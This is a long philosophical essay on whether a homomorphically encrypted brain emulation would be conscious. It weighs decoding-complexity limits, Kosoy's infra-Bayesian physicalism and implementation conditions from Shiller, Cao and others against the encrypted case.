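Masking comes from secure chips, such as those in payment cards. A thief can sometimes discover a chip's secrets by measuring how much power it draws. To prevent this, designers split each secret bit *a* into two shares, *a*₁ and *a*₂, whose XOR is *a*. One share is random, and so each share on its own tells the thief nothing. In a comment under her post, Taylor mentions that one can split a string into two random strings in this way, but says that she doesn't know how to extend the idea to computation in general. Chip designers do know how.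 To compute XOR, the chip combines the matching shares. To compute *a* AND *b*, it draws a new random bit *r* and calculates

*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *r*

*c*₂ = *r* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₂,

where ⊕ means XOR. The two copies of *r* cancel out, so *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ equals *a* AND *b*. In the table's example, *a* is split into 0 and 1, *b* into 1 and 0, and *r* is 1. This makes *c*₁ equal to 1 and *c*₂ equal to 0, which together stand for 1. If the chip does the steps of the second line in the order shown, no single wire ever gives away a secret bit.

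A designer could in principle run a whole brain emulation on masked hardware. Someone watching a single wire would see random bits, as with an encrypted emulation, and the machine would do several operations for each gate of the original. A picky theory that excludes this machine implies that protecting a computer against attackers who measure its power use can remove a mind.

We can build a simple argument from these cases. The ordinary machine is conscious, no step from one row to the next makes a difference to consciousness, and therefore the securely encrypted machine is conscious. As it stands, this looks like the old heap puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. A picky theorist may fairly reply that the ends of a series can really differ even if nobody can say exactly where the difference begins. Chalmers says his own argument doesn't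 have this form, because he gives separate reasons for thinking that the cases in the middle are impossible. The table provides no such reasons, but it does force the picky theorist to say what kind of difference matters, and then to accept the consequences for every machine that has it.

Several possible places to draw the line exclude too much. Requiring each bit to have a single physical form would exclude computers that use ordinary error correction, and requiring each bit to have its own location would also exclude masked ones. The last step in the table is a more natural place to draw the line, because it is the first at which nobody can be expected to recover the data from the machine. But toy encryption and secure encryption use the same arithmetic and differ only in the size of the numbers. The key gets gradually harder to find as it gets longer, so a theory that draws the line here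 must either choose an arbitrary length or let consciousness fade as the numbers grow. A line based on difficulty also has trouble with the case where the key is on the desk, because anyone who can use the key can read the encrypted emulation almost as easily as a masked one.

That leaves the step from masking to encryption. You need both shares to read a masked bit, and the chip uses both in its calculations. But the computer multiplies two ciphertexts without using the secret key needed to read them. A theorist could therefore propose that a machine has a mind only if whatever is needed to decode its states takes part in the computation. This would exclude encrypted emulations, even with the key nearby, and accept every machine above them in the table, so this step is the most promising place to draw the line.

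The proposal still faces two difficulties. Secure schemes do use the secret key when they refresh their ciphertexts, but in encrypted form, so the theorist has to explain why that doesn't count as taking part in the computation. It also isn't obvious why a mind should depend on whether the key takes part. We can decode an ordinary computer only if we know whether high voltage stands for 1 or 0, and that fact isn't a component of the computer either. The theorist could answer that a long secret key matters while a single bit of information doesn't, but would then again have to choose how long a key must be to matter.

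### Would you agree to an encrypted upload?

Suppose a doctor offers to scan your brain and run the emulation in a data center for a year while your body stays frozen. You trust the doctor but not the data center's owners, so the doctor offers to encrypt the emulation and keep the key in the office. At the end of the year, the doctor would decrypt you, and you would continue as a plain emulation. Whether you should agree depends on whether the encrypted emulation is conscious. If it is, encryption is an excellent way to protect your privacy. If it isn't, you would lose a year of your life but remember it as if you had lived it.

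You don't read your neurons to know that you are thinking of your sister. This weakens one objection to treating plain and encrypted computers alike, which is that you couldn't know your own mind without the key if your thoughts existed only as ciphertext. When you think of your sister and then say her name, one state of your brain leads to another without anyone decoding the first. The encrypted emulation gets from the thought to the name in the same way, gate by gate, without using the key to read either. A commenter under Taylor's post remarks that brains are already "in effect, encrypted", because we can't trace how their wiring produces what people do. That is a good answer to the worry about self-knowledge, but it overstates the likeness, since being ignorant of how brains work is different from facing a code designed to resist everyone.

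You might ask the doctor to decrypt your state every evening and check that you are well. This could reassure your family, but if you aren't conscious during the encrypted runs, it is hard to see how the check could make you conscious. A decrypted state stored in a file computes nothing, and the next day's run is encrypted again.

Trying the procedure for a day first wouldn't help either, because everyone, including a picky theorist, predicts that you would come back and say it had felt normal. Similarly, Chalmers says that a person who had his switch installed would report that nothing had changed. This wouldn't be a proof, though he thinks it would be hard to dispute.

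Even somebody who finds the five arguments convincing might refuse the encrypted year. If you think there is a 90% chance that it would be a real one, you still face a 10% chance of losing it, which a plain upload on a computer you trust would avoid. Choosing the plain upload for that reason doesn't make you a picky theorist. The same uncertainty counts against Taylor's firm, because a manager who is 90% sure that the encrypted workers feel nothing still accepts a 10% chance that they experience every hour of their work.

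## Drawing the line at computations that can be read without the key

Chalmers's account of implementation doesn't limit how complicated a decoding map may be or how long it may take to compute. A theorist who wants to exclude encrypted computation can add such a limit, and say that a system runs a program only if some simple or fast map leads from its physical states to the program's states. The encrypted computer would then seem to fail, because as far as anyone knows, nobody can read its memory efficiently without the key. There is also a reason to adopt the limit that doesn't depend on encryption, since it would block the conclusion that Putnam's rock runs every program.

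### A waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson argued for a limit of this kind in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). His example is a waterfall, where the laws of physics carry each possible starting state of the water to a different final state. Suppose that s1 leads to t1, s2 to t2 and s3 to t3. To make the waterfall compute the rule that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2, we only have to label s1, s2 and s3 as 1, 2 and 3, and t1, t2 and t3 as 3, 1 and 2. With enough states and the right labels, the waterfall can also play chess. Some philosophers conclude that what a system computes always depends on an observer.

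Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need one procedure to turn a chess position into a starting state and another to read a good move off the final state. But whoever labels the final states must already know the good moves. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that ignores the waterfall and needs about the same time and memory.

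Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty when they ask which problems are the hardest among those that computers can solve in polynomial time. To show that problem A is at least as hard as problem B, they translate B into A. If the translator may use polynomial time, it can solve B directly without using A, so every problem counts as one of the hardest. They therefore restrict the translator, for instance by letting its working memory grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson thinks philosophers should do the same, so that if we say a waterfall plays chess, our translation must be too weak to play chess by itself.

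*Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) proves that if nothing limits the encoder and decoder, a trivial Turing machine can count as simulating a universal one, because the decoder does all the computing. For example, a machine that only adds a mark to its tape at every step would count as running a chess program if the decoder counted the marks and then ran the program for that many steps.

The philosopher Jeff Buechner reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, summarized in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* (Hensel and Miłkowski, 2014). If arbitrary labels were enough for computation, a rock could compute every function in the same amount of time, but complexity theory proves that some functions take longer than others. In a closing note to her post, Taylor mentions Buechner's proposal to allow only computationally realistic interpretations, so that no rock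 counts as solving the halting problem (deciding, for every program, whether it ever stops).

A theory may still need to limit which mappings count, even if it adopts Chalmers's requirement that states have separate parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a recent result by Sutter and colleagues that revives the threat of trivial implementations. The translations in that result look gerrymandered and the mappings have to be very complex, so limiting complexity is a natural response.

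Suppose we encrypt a chess position, have an encrypted computer run a chess program on it, and decrypt the move it chooses. In a scheme based on learning with errors, encrypting and decrypting consist mostly of multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. Neither step involves any chess. Without the computer, we would have an encrypted position but no move. Decryption needs little more working memory than a running total, so even the weak translator that complexity theorists allow could do it. The encrypted computer also takes longer to run harder programs, as Buechner argues a real computer should.

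Encrypting a problem doesn't add its answer to the input. Aaronson points out that factoring would be trivial if we wrote every number as a list of its prime factors, and that this would no longer be the usual factoring problem. But encrypting a number doesn't make it any easier to factor.

The limit that rules out the waterfall therefore does not rule out the encrypted computer, provided that the translator may use the key. To exclude the encrypted computer, the picky theorist needs a stricter limit that forbids the translator from using the key. The waterfall case gives us no reason to adopt this stricter limit.

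### Counting the bits in the map

Brian Tomasik proposes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that we give complicated maps less weight instead of drawing a sharp line. In an ordinary computer, one rule about voltages covers every memory cell. If a map needs a separate rule for each cell, the computation is hidden in the rules, and Tomasik would give the map very little weight. He suggests measuring a map's complexity by *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a full description of the physical system into a description of the computation. The map's weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves it. To work out how much a system matters morally, he would add up the value of all the computations we could find in it, each multiplied by its weight.

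A forum commenter in 2014 applied this weighting to encryption and concluded that an encrypted mind is conscious but counts for less, by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the length of the key. Suppose the operator's software generated the key from a random 128-bit number. Including this number makes the map 128 bits longer, which multiplies the weight by 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If the weight measures how much an experience matters, a year of encrypted life matters about as much as 10⁻³¹ seconds of unencrypted life.

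The penalty is smaller if the key is on a disk beside the computer and we count the disk as part of the system. The map then only has to include the key's address on the disk. A disk of 137 gigabytes holds about 2⁴⁰ bits, so an address takes 40 bits and the weight is about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The encrypted year now counts as much as 29 microseconds of unencrypted life. Its weight is 3 × 10²⁶ times larger than before, although nothing about the computer has changed.

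Even 29 microseconds is close to nothing, so a picky theorist might be happy with this result, but the same rule can penalize unencrypted computers far more heavily. The key adds only 128 bits, or 16 bytes. To read the memory of an ordinary computer, we have to know how it represents numbers, where the operating system has put each part of the program, and a good deal more. If one unencrypted computer's layout takes 100 bytes more to describe than another's, the weight of anyone emulated on it falls by a factor of about 10²⁴¹. The choice of programming language for writing the maps can also change their lengths by much more than 16 bytes. A fixed limit on length has the opposite fault, because any limit high enough to admit ordinary computers will probably also admit encrypted ones, whose maps need only another 16 bytes.

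The map also doesn't have to contain the key. A secure encrypted computer contains a public evaluation key, which normally fits only one secret key, so the map can try every key until one fits and then decrypt with it. Written as a program, this might be a few hundred bits long, which is no shorter than writing out a 128-bit key. But the program stays almost the same length however long the key is. A key of a million random bits would take a million bits to write out, while the search program would still be a few hundred bits long. Tomasik's measure doesn't limit how long the map may run, so on this measure a longer key soon stops making a difference.

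The search needs something to test the keys against. The two-key machine of Wegloop and Vach has no evaluation key, so a map for it could only check whether the decrypted data looked like a sensible video. Both keys would pass, and the map would need roughly one more bit to specify which one to use. The two readings would then have similar weights, which fits the view that the machine performs both computations.

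### Charging for time

A program that searches through 2¹²⁸ keys can be short, but it would take far too long to finish. If what matters is whether anyone could read the computer, we should count running time as well as program length. A common way to do this is to add the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length in bits. This adds at least 128 bits for the search, so its total is no lower than that of writing out a 128-bit key. Lengthening the key then lowers the weight only as long as it makes the encryption harder to break, which seems right for a theory about readability.

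The table compares several maps for a brain emulation with the map for a plain computer. It assumes that each hidden bit has a ciphertext of 22,400 bits (700 numbers of 32 bits each), as in the earlier example.

| Decoding map | Extra length, in bits | Extra charge for time, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain computer | 0 | 0 |
| Encrypted computer, using the key's address | 40 | About 14 |
| Encrypted computer, with the key written into the map | 128 | About 14 |
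| Encrypted computer, searching for the key | A few hundred | At least 128 |
| List of whole numbers, with the emulation written into the map | About 10¹⁴ | Grows with the length of the run |

The last row adapts an example from *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. A list of consecutive whole numbers can "implement" any program if each number *N* stands for the program's *N*th step. But the map from numbers to steps then has to contain the program and its data. For an emulated brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 10¹⁴ bits, even at one bit per synapse. The essay argues that a system really performs a computation if the map is simple *compared with the program*. An encrypted computer meets this criterion, because a 128-bit key is tiny compared with 10¹⁴ bits.

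Penalizing reading time by adding the logarithm of the number of steps amounts to dividing the weight by the number of steps. A computer that stores every bit three times, to guard against errors, takes about three times as long to read, so somebody emulated on it would count for about a third as much as somebody emulated on a computer without the backup copies. It is hard to believe that making a computer more reliable makes the person emulated on it count for less.

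We could avoid this result by setting a cutoff, so that a system runs a program only if someone could read the program's states in fewer than, say, 2¹⁰⁰ steps. This accepts the computer with backup copies and rejects an encrypted computer whose key nobody has. But it also accepts an encrypted computer whose key is on the desk, since reading the key takes few steps, and a picky theorist was supposed to reject that computer.

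The number 2¹⁰⁰ is also arbitrary. Requiring "polynomial time" instead doesn't solve the problem, because a polynomial limit is about how the work grows as keys get longer, whereas an actual computer has one key of one length. Aaronson discusses the same difficulty with chess. Perfect play on a standard board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial because it is a fixed number. He replies that in practice, growth rates usually do explain why particular cases are hard. That is a good explanation of why nobody can read the computer's memory, but to decide whether the person emulated on it is in pain, we need an actual number of steps, and nothing about pain gives us a reason to choose one.

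### Alice in infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy has a more principled reason for excluding encrypted minds, based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she and Alexander Appel published in 2021. She told Filan in the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that they wanted to know how a reasoner can locate itself in a world it describes from the outside. Physics describes particles and fields, but not what a person will see when she turns her head.

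A Bayesian assigns a single probability to each possibility. An infra-Bayesian may use a set of probability distributions, and judges a plan by how well it does under the least favorable of them. Suppose Alice sees a 0 or a 1 every day, and has some good ideas about the pattern on even days but none about odd days. If she is a Bayesian, she has to choose probabilities for the odd days, perhaps 50–50, and Kosoy says a wrong choice can prevent her from learning the pattern on the even days too. If she is an infra-Bayesian, she doesn't have to choose specific probabilities for the odd days.

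In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about what happens physically and what programs output. Suppose a calculator is multiplying two very long numbers. Alice doesn't know the product, but she knows the calculator will display it, so her beliefs about arithmetic are linked to her beliefs about the screen. To find out whether the universe is running a program, she compares the physical histories she would expect if the program outputs 0 with those she would expect if it outputs 1. If the two cases have no histories in common, the universe is running the program. If they have the same histories, it isn't, or at least she can't be sure that it is. A partial overlap gives a probability that the universe is running the program.

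The theory needs sets of probabilities because the comparison works only if Alice is uncertain of the program's output. If she were already certain of it, as she is of the answer to 2 + 2, there would be no second case to compare, and the theory would count the program as running no matter what the world was like.

Alice looks for herself in the same way. Her own program takes in everything she has seen and puts out what she does next. If the world would be different if she raised her left hand instead of her right on seeing a red room, the hypothesis predicts that she will see a red room. The number of copies of her doesn't affect this prediction. Kosoy asks whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains two copies of the program it runs, and thinks there is no good way to decide. So backup copies in a computer don't reduce the weight the theory gives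 to the mind it runs.

In the original version, every hypothesis allowed for all programs to be running, so the theory could never rule out that any particular program was running. Roughly speaking, a reasoner also had to consider more running programs at least as good as fewer, so nothing could be worse than death. A revision in April 2025 removed both oddities.

Kosoy applied the theory to Gottesman's Alice in 2022, in a comment under Aaronson's post. She thought that a rigorous proof should be possible, but offered only an informal sketch:

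1. Alice experiences X if and only if the universe is running the program "Alice" with input X.
2. The universe is running a program if and only if its physical history would be different if the program's outputs were different.
3. Alice's own model of the world, which combines what she knows about physics and about mathematics, determines what would be different.
4. If the computer running Alice is encrypted, she can't predict how its states are related to what her program outputs. According to her model, the states are more or less random in every case.
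5. So Alice shouldn't expect to experience anything inside the encryption, unless perhaps she knows the key or has enough computing power to find it by brute force.

In the toy scheme with key 101, suppose that Alice's program is about to answer yes or no, and that 1 stands for yes. The computer will store a number such as 714 for yes or 305 for no. Someone who knows the key can predict that the remainder after division by 101 will be odd for yes and even for no. Without the key, and with numbers of a secure size, Alice can predict only that the stored number will look random.

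The argument depends mainly on the third step. If Alice's program had answered differently, the computer would have stored a different number, so by Chalmers's standard the universe is running Alice. Kosoy gets the opposite result because her standard depends instead on what Alice can work out about what would have happened.

Even if we accept the third step, the sketch doesn't seem to support a picky theorist. Suppose the key is written on a piece of paper on the desk, and Alice hasn't read it. The physical history in the second step includes the paper as well as the computer. Alice knows how decryption works, so she can predict that the number on the paper will decrypt the computer's memory to yes if her program answers yes, and to no if it answers no. These are different histories, so the universe is running Alice even though she doesn't know the key.

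A similar problem threatens the sketch even without the paper. The computer's public evaluation key fits only one secret key, so mathematically it too determines whether the memory encodes yes or no. No history belongs to both cases, even though nobody can efficiently tell which case a given history belongs to. The fourth step works only if Alice's model treats the two cases as the same because she can't tell them apart. A rigorous version would have to specify exactly how limited her model is, and the verdict on encrypted minds may depend on that choice.

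Kosoy also suspects the theory implies that no one inside a black hole, real or simulated, has experiences, because outsiders can't feasibly figure out what is happening there. She hasn't worked out the details. If she is right, some people will see this as a reason to doubt the theory.

### Why should it matter what an observer can compute?

A commenter under Taylor's post uses the example of a rainbow to object to Taylor's claim that an encrypted mind goes beyond physics. The state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks to you, but it may be infeasible for anyone to work out that appearance from a complete list of particles. We don't conclude from this that you see nothing. The example counts equally against a theorist who thinks that a mind nobody can read isn't there.

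Taylor doubts that the rainbow is so hard to read. Most large-scale facts don't seem to be hidden the way encrypted ones are. Even with turbulence, she says, we could read the present flow from the positions of the particles, though we couldn't predict it far ahead.

Taylor also gives a reason why efficiency might matter. When we see the result of a hard calculation, such as newly mined bitcoin, we assume that the calculation happened somewhere. She thinks that some reasonably efficient process must likewise produce our experiences. Picking an encrypted mind out of the computer's physical state is a hard calculation, so it too would have to happen somewhere, and Taylor suspects that reality may contain more than physics describes. A picky theorist could answer instead that the calculation never happens and that there is no mind to pick out.

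But the hard calculation is only a translation for outsiders, and the encrypted Alice doesn't need it to think. Similarly, scholars have failed for generations to read some ancient scripts that the people who wrote in them could read easily.

Kosoy could reply that the observer in her sketch is Alice herself rather than an outsider. Alice is deciding whether to let someone upload her, and what she can work out surely affects what she ought to expect. But her expectations might be reasonable and still wrong. If Alice has no idea what the billionth digit of pi is, she has no reason to bet on a 7, but the digit may still be a 7. Kosoy's first step is about what Alice experiences as well as what she should expect. Read literally, the sketch allows that telling Alice the key before the upload could turn a year without experience into a year with it, even though the encrypted computer would do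 the same kind of arithmetic either way.

Tomasik can accept such results more easily because he doesn't think there is a deeper fact about who is conscious. On his view, we attribute consciousness to physical systems, much as we count some objects as tables and not others. We may then prefer readable systems. But a theorist who defends the preference this way has decided which computers to care about, and can't say that people who accept encrypted minds have overlooked anything.

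A rule about readability also needs a definition of who counts as a reader. Another commenter under Taylor's post points out that anyone with the public key can encrypt an emulation of themselves and have it examine the encrypted mind from the inside. Matt Leifer, commenting on Aaronson's post, asks what would happen if we encrypted everyone who wanted to know what Alice had found out. They could ask her. We could use the public key to send them letters, although we couldn't read their replies. Excluding these readers on the grounds that encrypted people aren't conscious would be circular. If we exclude them because they can't report back to us, we need to explain why Alice's mind should depend on our getting a report.

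The rule must also specify which methods of reading count. If only known methods count, a mathematician who publishes a fast attack on the encryption can make an emulated person conscious without touching the computer. If undiscovered methods count too, a proof that P equals NP would show that the encrypted emulations had been conscious all along. If an encryption scheme resists ordinary computers but not quantum ones, the theorist also has to decide which kind of computer the reader may use.

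### Could anyone read a brain?

Engineers choose the decoding maps for the computers they build, but *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) notes that natural systems don't come with one. Nobody can yet read a person's thoughts in full from the state of their brain, so a rule that required a known decoding map would exclude all of us. The rule can therefore require only that an efficient map exists. J Bostock, commenting on Taylor's post, sees no reason why such a map should exist for a brain, even for someone who knows the brain's complete physical state.

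There are some reasons to think brains would pass. Taylor imagines a scan of a small animal that shows every cell, and expects that working out the larger structures would be difficult only in ordinary ways. Another commenter points out that an investigator could watch what the brain's owner sees and does, and could notice when the brain returned to a state similar to an earlier one. Encryption hides both kinds of clue. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that speed matters too. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and pressure to be fast may push brains, like artificial neural networks, toward simpler representations.

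None of this proves that a brain is readable, and we can't infer it just because a brain computes, since an encrypted computer computes too. Brains do even worse if we give shorter maps more weight, because the map for a brain has to deal with cells and chemicals that no engineer laid out tidily. If that map is just one kilobyte longer than the map for a plain emulation, a person's brain gets far less weight than an emulation of it encrypted with a 128-bit key.

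Suppose that neurologists examine a dentist and discover that her brain does all its work in a code as hard to break as encryption based on learning with errors. The nerves from her eyes and ears encode what comes in, and the nerves to her muscles decode what goes out. She says that her knee hurts. If people are conscious only when others could read their brains efficiently without the key, then her knee doesn't hurt. The theorist can avoid this conclusion by pointing out that her nerves contain the key, where investigators could find it. But investigators could also find a key left on the desk beside an encrypted computer. The theorist might answer that the dentist's key is a working part of her nervous system, while the one on the desk is not part of the computer's workings. That difference may be important, but it concerns how the two systems work rather than how easily anyone can read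 them.

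## Drawing the line at the physical process or the causal structure

Two computers can reach the same answers in very different ways, and a theorist may think that whether a computer has a mind depends on how it reaches them. A theory of this kind excludes encrypted computation, regardless of who can read the machine, because of the physical form of the machine's states, how those states act on one another, or how the machine uses the key.

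Any such theory still has to accept the ordinary computer and reject the encrypted one, for a reason that would appeal to someone who had never heard of homomorphic encryption. We can test a theory on three machines. The plain program is the emulation as a programmer would normally write it. The plain circuit is the same emulation rewritten as a fixed set of gates that operate on readable data. The encrypted circuit runs those gates on ciphertexts.

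A condition that the machine's operations must vary with what the person is thinking, for example, excludes both circuits, because neither of them branches.

Functionalists can add conditions on the process. As Schwitzgebel points out in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, functionalism alone doesn't imply that a digital computer has a mind whenever it runs the right program.

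### Critics of multiple realizability

A theory that accepts digital computers but rejects encrypted computation would be easier to defend if minds had fewer possible realizers than Putnam thought. *Multiple realizability revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale, 1999) examines how neuroscientists divide the brain into areas. They use psychological measures and comparisons between species, which would make little sense if similar minds routinely had unrelated brains. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that multiple realization is unlikely, at least among organic life forms.

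They also explain why multiple realizability seems so common. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) summarizes their explanation. We use one coarse word, "pain", for what happens in a human and in an octopus, but we describe their brains in fine detail. If we described both coarsely, the brains would have about as much in common as the pains, and if we described both finely, the pains would differ too. A blog post, *What is "the grain problem"?*, raises the question of what would count as a coarse or fine description of a brain. Vision, color vision and normal three-color vision are increasingly fine descriptions, but it is less clear what the matching steps are for cells.

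This explanation doesn't work for the encrypted emulation. The plain and encrypted circuits match however finely we describe the emulated person's psychology, even down to the bit on each wire, although the contents of their computer memory look nothing alike. If both machines have a psychology, they are a clearer example of multiple realization than the human and the octopus.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists Lawrence Shapiro's work from 2000 and his 2016 book with Thomas Polger among recent challenges to multiple realizability. Shapiro's test is that two things realize a kind in different ways only if they do its job in different ways. A red corkscrew and a blue one don't pass, because color plays no part in pulling a cork. The encrypted circuit passes easily, because multiplying enormous numbers is a different way to compute AND from switching a couple of transistors.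 Cao says that Polger and Shapiro favor an updated version of the old theory that identifies kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. Anyone who accepts that theory will probably deny that the plain emulation is conscious as well.

Cao argues that a function limits what can perform it. Besides firing, neurons respond to nitric oxide and other chemicals that spread outside the synapses, depend on neighboring cells called astrocytes, and keep changing their own connections. Evolution has also tangled the processes that feed the brain with those that handle information. All of this makes Chalmers's replacement chips harder to build. Cao doubts whether anything very different from a brain could have the same organization, though she doesn't deny that a system with that organization would have the same experiences. Her doubt already applies to the unencrypted emulation.

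A picky theorist could borrow a narrower point from Cao, that many mental states depend on speed and the right timing between a creature and its surroundings. An encrypted emulation controlling a robot on a tennis court would run so slowly that the match would end long before it finished seeing the serve. But the timing would be right if the emulated person played on a simulated court that ran at the same slow pace. A timing requirement would also exclude an unencrypted emulation on a slow enough computer and accept an encrypted one on a fast enough computer.

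### Conditions on the parts and states of a machine

*Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) surveys ways a computer might have the right organization and still fail to be conscious. Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research organization Rethink Priorities, treats an organization as a long list of claims with labels in place of names, such as "if part A is in state X and part B is in state Y, part A goes into state U". On the most liberal view, a system has the organization if any way of dividing it into parts and states makes all the claims true, so some very odd systems qualify.

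One of them is the Number Mapper, a computer with three registers. The first holds a number for everything a person is perceiving, the second a number for the total state of the person's brain, and the third a number for what the person does. On every cycle, the computer looks up the first two numbers in a gigantic table and writes down the numbers for the next brain state and behavior. Its designers assigned the numbers arbitrarily, so the numbers for brain states in which neuron 5,000 is firing have nothing physically in common. Shiller finds it plausible that the Number Mapper isn't conscious, and suggests excluding it by requiring states to be natural, in the sense that blue is a more natural property than "blue if first seen before 2000, otherwise green".

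The Number Mapper would probably still seem mindless if its numbers weren't arbitrary. Suppose its designers renumber everything so that the 5,000th digit is 1 exactly when neuron 5,000 fires. All the states are now natural, but the computer still looks everything up in a table, and few people who denied that it had a mind would change their view. An encrypted 1 looks unnatural in the same way as the original numbers, but this probably doesn't give a picky theorist an independent reason to reject encrypted computation.

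Shiller then lists seven features of present-day computers that might prevent them from being conscious. The table shows each as a condition, applied first to the plain circuit running on an ordinary computer and then to the encrypted circuit.

| Condition | What it requires | Plain circuit | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Different structures look different, even to someone who hasn't traced the program | Fails, because all memory cells are alike | Makes it worse |
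| Simplicity | A short route leads from the hardware to the functional state | Doubtful, because of pointers and address tables | Adds a step |
| Causal integration | The parts themselves do the causing | Fails, because data sit in memory until a processor changes them | None |
| Continuity | The same material plays the same part over time | Fails, because software moves data around | None |
| Robustness | Small physical changes leave the state as it was | Fails, because one wrong bit can crash a program | Little |
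| Order | Physical details relate to states in a systematic way | Mostly passes | Fails |
| Attachment | Each part has definite material while it is playing its role | Doubtful when processors share the work | None |

Shiller supports causal integration and continuity with a thought experiment. A machine takes in a frozen human brain, dismantles it, and builds a new frozen brain in the state the old one would have reached a moment later. It then repeats the process with the new brain. The series of brains matches somebody's conscious experience step by step, but Shiller's intuition is that none of it is conscious. A computer does something similar when it reads one set of values and writes the next set somewhere else. Anyone persuaded by this example has to question whether ordinary computers can be conscious, as much as encrypted ones.

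Order is the only condition on the list that the plain circuit mostly meets and encryption clearly breaks. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, though, the number 1 and the largest number below it differ in 24 bits, while 1 and 2 differ in only eight, so two nearly identical levels of neural activity can look very different in plain memory. The theorist can correctly answer that a short, public rule explains the format, but then the condition is once again about how easily someone can read the machine.

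Shiller comes close to recommending encryption as a way to make neural networks less likely to be conscious. Engineers could store a network's values in encrypted form and decrypt them only inside the processor, or invent a number format so arbitrary that nobody could tell what a stored value meant without studying the circuits that used it. They might also encrypt only the pain processing in an emulated brain. The emulated person would still wince and complain but, like Chalmers's Joe, would be sincerely mistaken about what they felt.

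Shiller offers this as a way to change the odds, not as a discovery about pain, and is ambivalent about how much most of the conditions matter. The proposal therefore doesn't amount to a picky theory. A theorist who wants one has to keep the condition about order, drop the ones that exclude plain computers, and explain the choice. If the theorist is wrong, the pain is still there after encryption and is only harder to notice.

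### Giving every function its own hardware

Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, combines several of these concerns into the idea of enbrainment. A system is enbrained to the degree that each major part of its algorithm has its own hardware, which keeps doing that job and does it only for that system. Brains seem fairly enbrained, since the visual cortex handles vision year after year, but ordinary computers are not, because every program uses the same few registers.

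One of Shiller's examples is a bitcoin-mining chip, which repeatedly computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string. Each step has its own circuitry. RANDOM.ORG, which generates random numbers from atmospheric noise, also uses dedicated hardware, but it isn't fully enbrained because it serves thousands of unrelated users.

There are reasons to require enbrainment that have nothing to do with encryption. It may help explain why a rock doesn't run every program, and some philosophers think that a person survives only as long as the physical basis of their consciousness does. But an engineer could etch the plain circuit into silicon with a separate place for each gate, and could do the same for the encrypted circuit by giving every encrypted gate its own multiplier. Both chips would be enbrained, while the plain program on a laptop would not. The bitcoin chip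 is already an example of fully dedicated hardware processing numbers that look like noise. A theorist who requires enbrainment in the hope of excluding only encrypted minds might therefore have to accept an encrypted person on a custom chip and reject a plain one in a data center.

### A dilemma for conditions on implementation

Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, pose a dilemma for anyone who accepts that the right computation is enough for consciousness but adds demanding conditions on what counts as performing it. Their main target is Shiller's conditions, which rule out conventional computers, but the dilemma applies equally to a condition that rules out only encrypted computation.

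If the condition applies to all computation, then an encrypted computer that works out someone's tax bill isn't computing, which is absurd, since it reliably returns the right amount. If the condition applies only to the computations involved in consciousness, Dung and Kersten call it ad hoc, like saying that what it takes for parts to make up a house depends on whether the parts are wood or concrete. The condition also loses its best support, because the need to avoid saying that rocks compute everything is a reason to limit what counts as computation in general.

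Dung and Kersten allow one way to avoid the problem, which is to stop claiming that computation is enough for a mind. Most picky theorists have already dropped that claim, but they still have to say what else a mind needs.

### States with an identity of their own

Shiller's paper on enbrainment offers the start of an answer. Patterns-first functionalists look for the right pattern wherever it occurs, even among things that form a system only because of the pattern. Systems-first functionalists start with things that already have an identity independent of the pattern, then ask whether they are related in the right way. Shiller uses this distinction to ask which parts of a machine can play a functional role, and a picky theorist could extend it to the machine's states.

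A wire can be at high voltage whether or not it belongs to a computer. In the toy scheme, an encryption of 1 leaves an odd remainder when divided by 101, but nothing about the stored number itself makes 101 more important than 103. 101 matters only because of how the machine was set up and how its numbers behave together. A systems-first functionalist could therefore say that the encrypted circuit has the right pattern but no independently real states to carry it.

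This position is respectable, and its reason for treating plain and encrypted chips differently applies far beyond cryptography. However, it has trouble with the plain program. In an ordinary computer, a chain of pointers and instructions makes a stretch of memory the record of a particular synapse. Shiller doubts that such things exist independently of the computations they support. A strict version of the condition would then accept emulations only on special hardware. A looser version could let the program's instructions determine what each piece of memory stands for, but the encrypted circuit's operations determine that too.

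Brains may not meet the strict version either. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes findings from Earl Miller's laboratory that the exact neurons maintaining a single memory vary from trial to trial. In response, Miller looks for the stable state in the brain's electric fields. If it isn't there, the different groups of neurons may share mainly the role they play.

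### Does the key have to be at work?

The dentist with the encrypted brain, whose nerves use the key, suggests a different condition. Perhaps a machine's states represent something only when some part of the machine can use what they represent. Campero and colleagues report that Cao has defended a similar view of representation in general, on which a state represents something only if a downstream user relies on it for a practical purpose.

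The view is independent of encryption, but it doesn't clearly exclude the encrypted circuit, because that circuit's later gates use the results of earlier ones without decoding them, as gates in an unencrypted circuit do.

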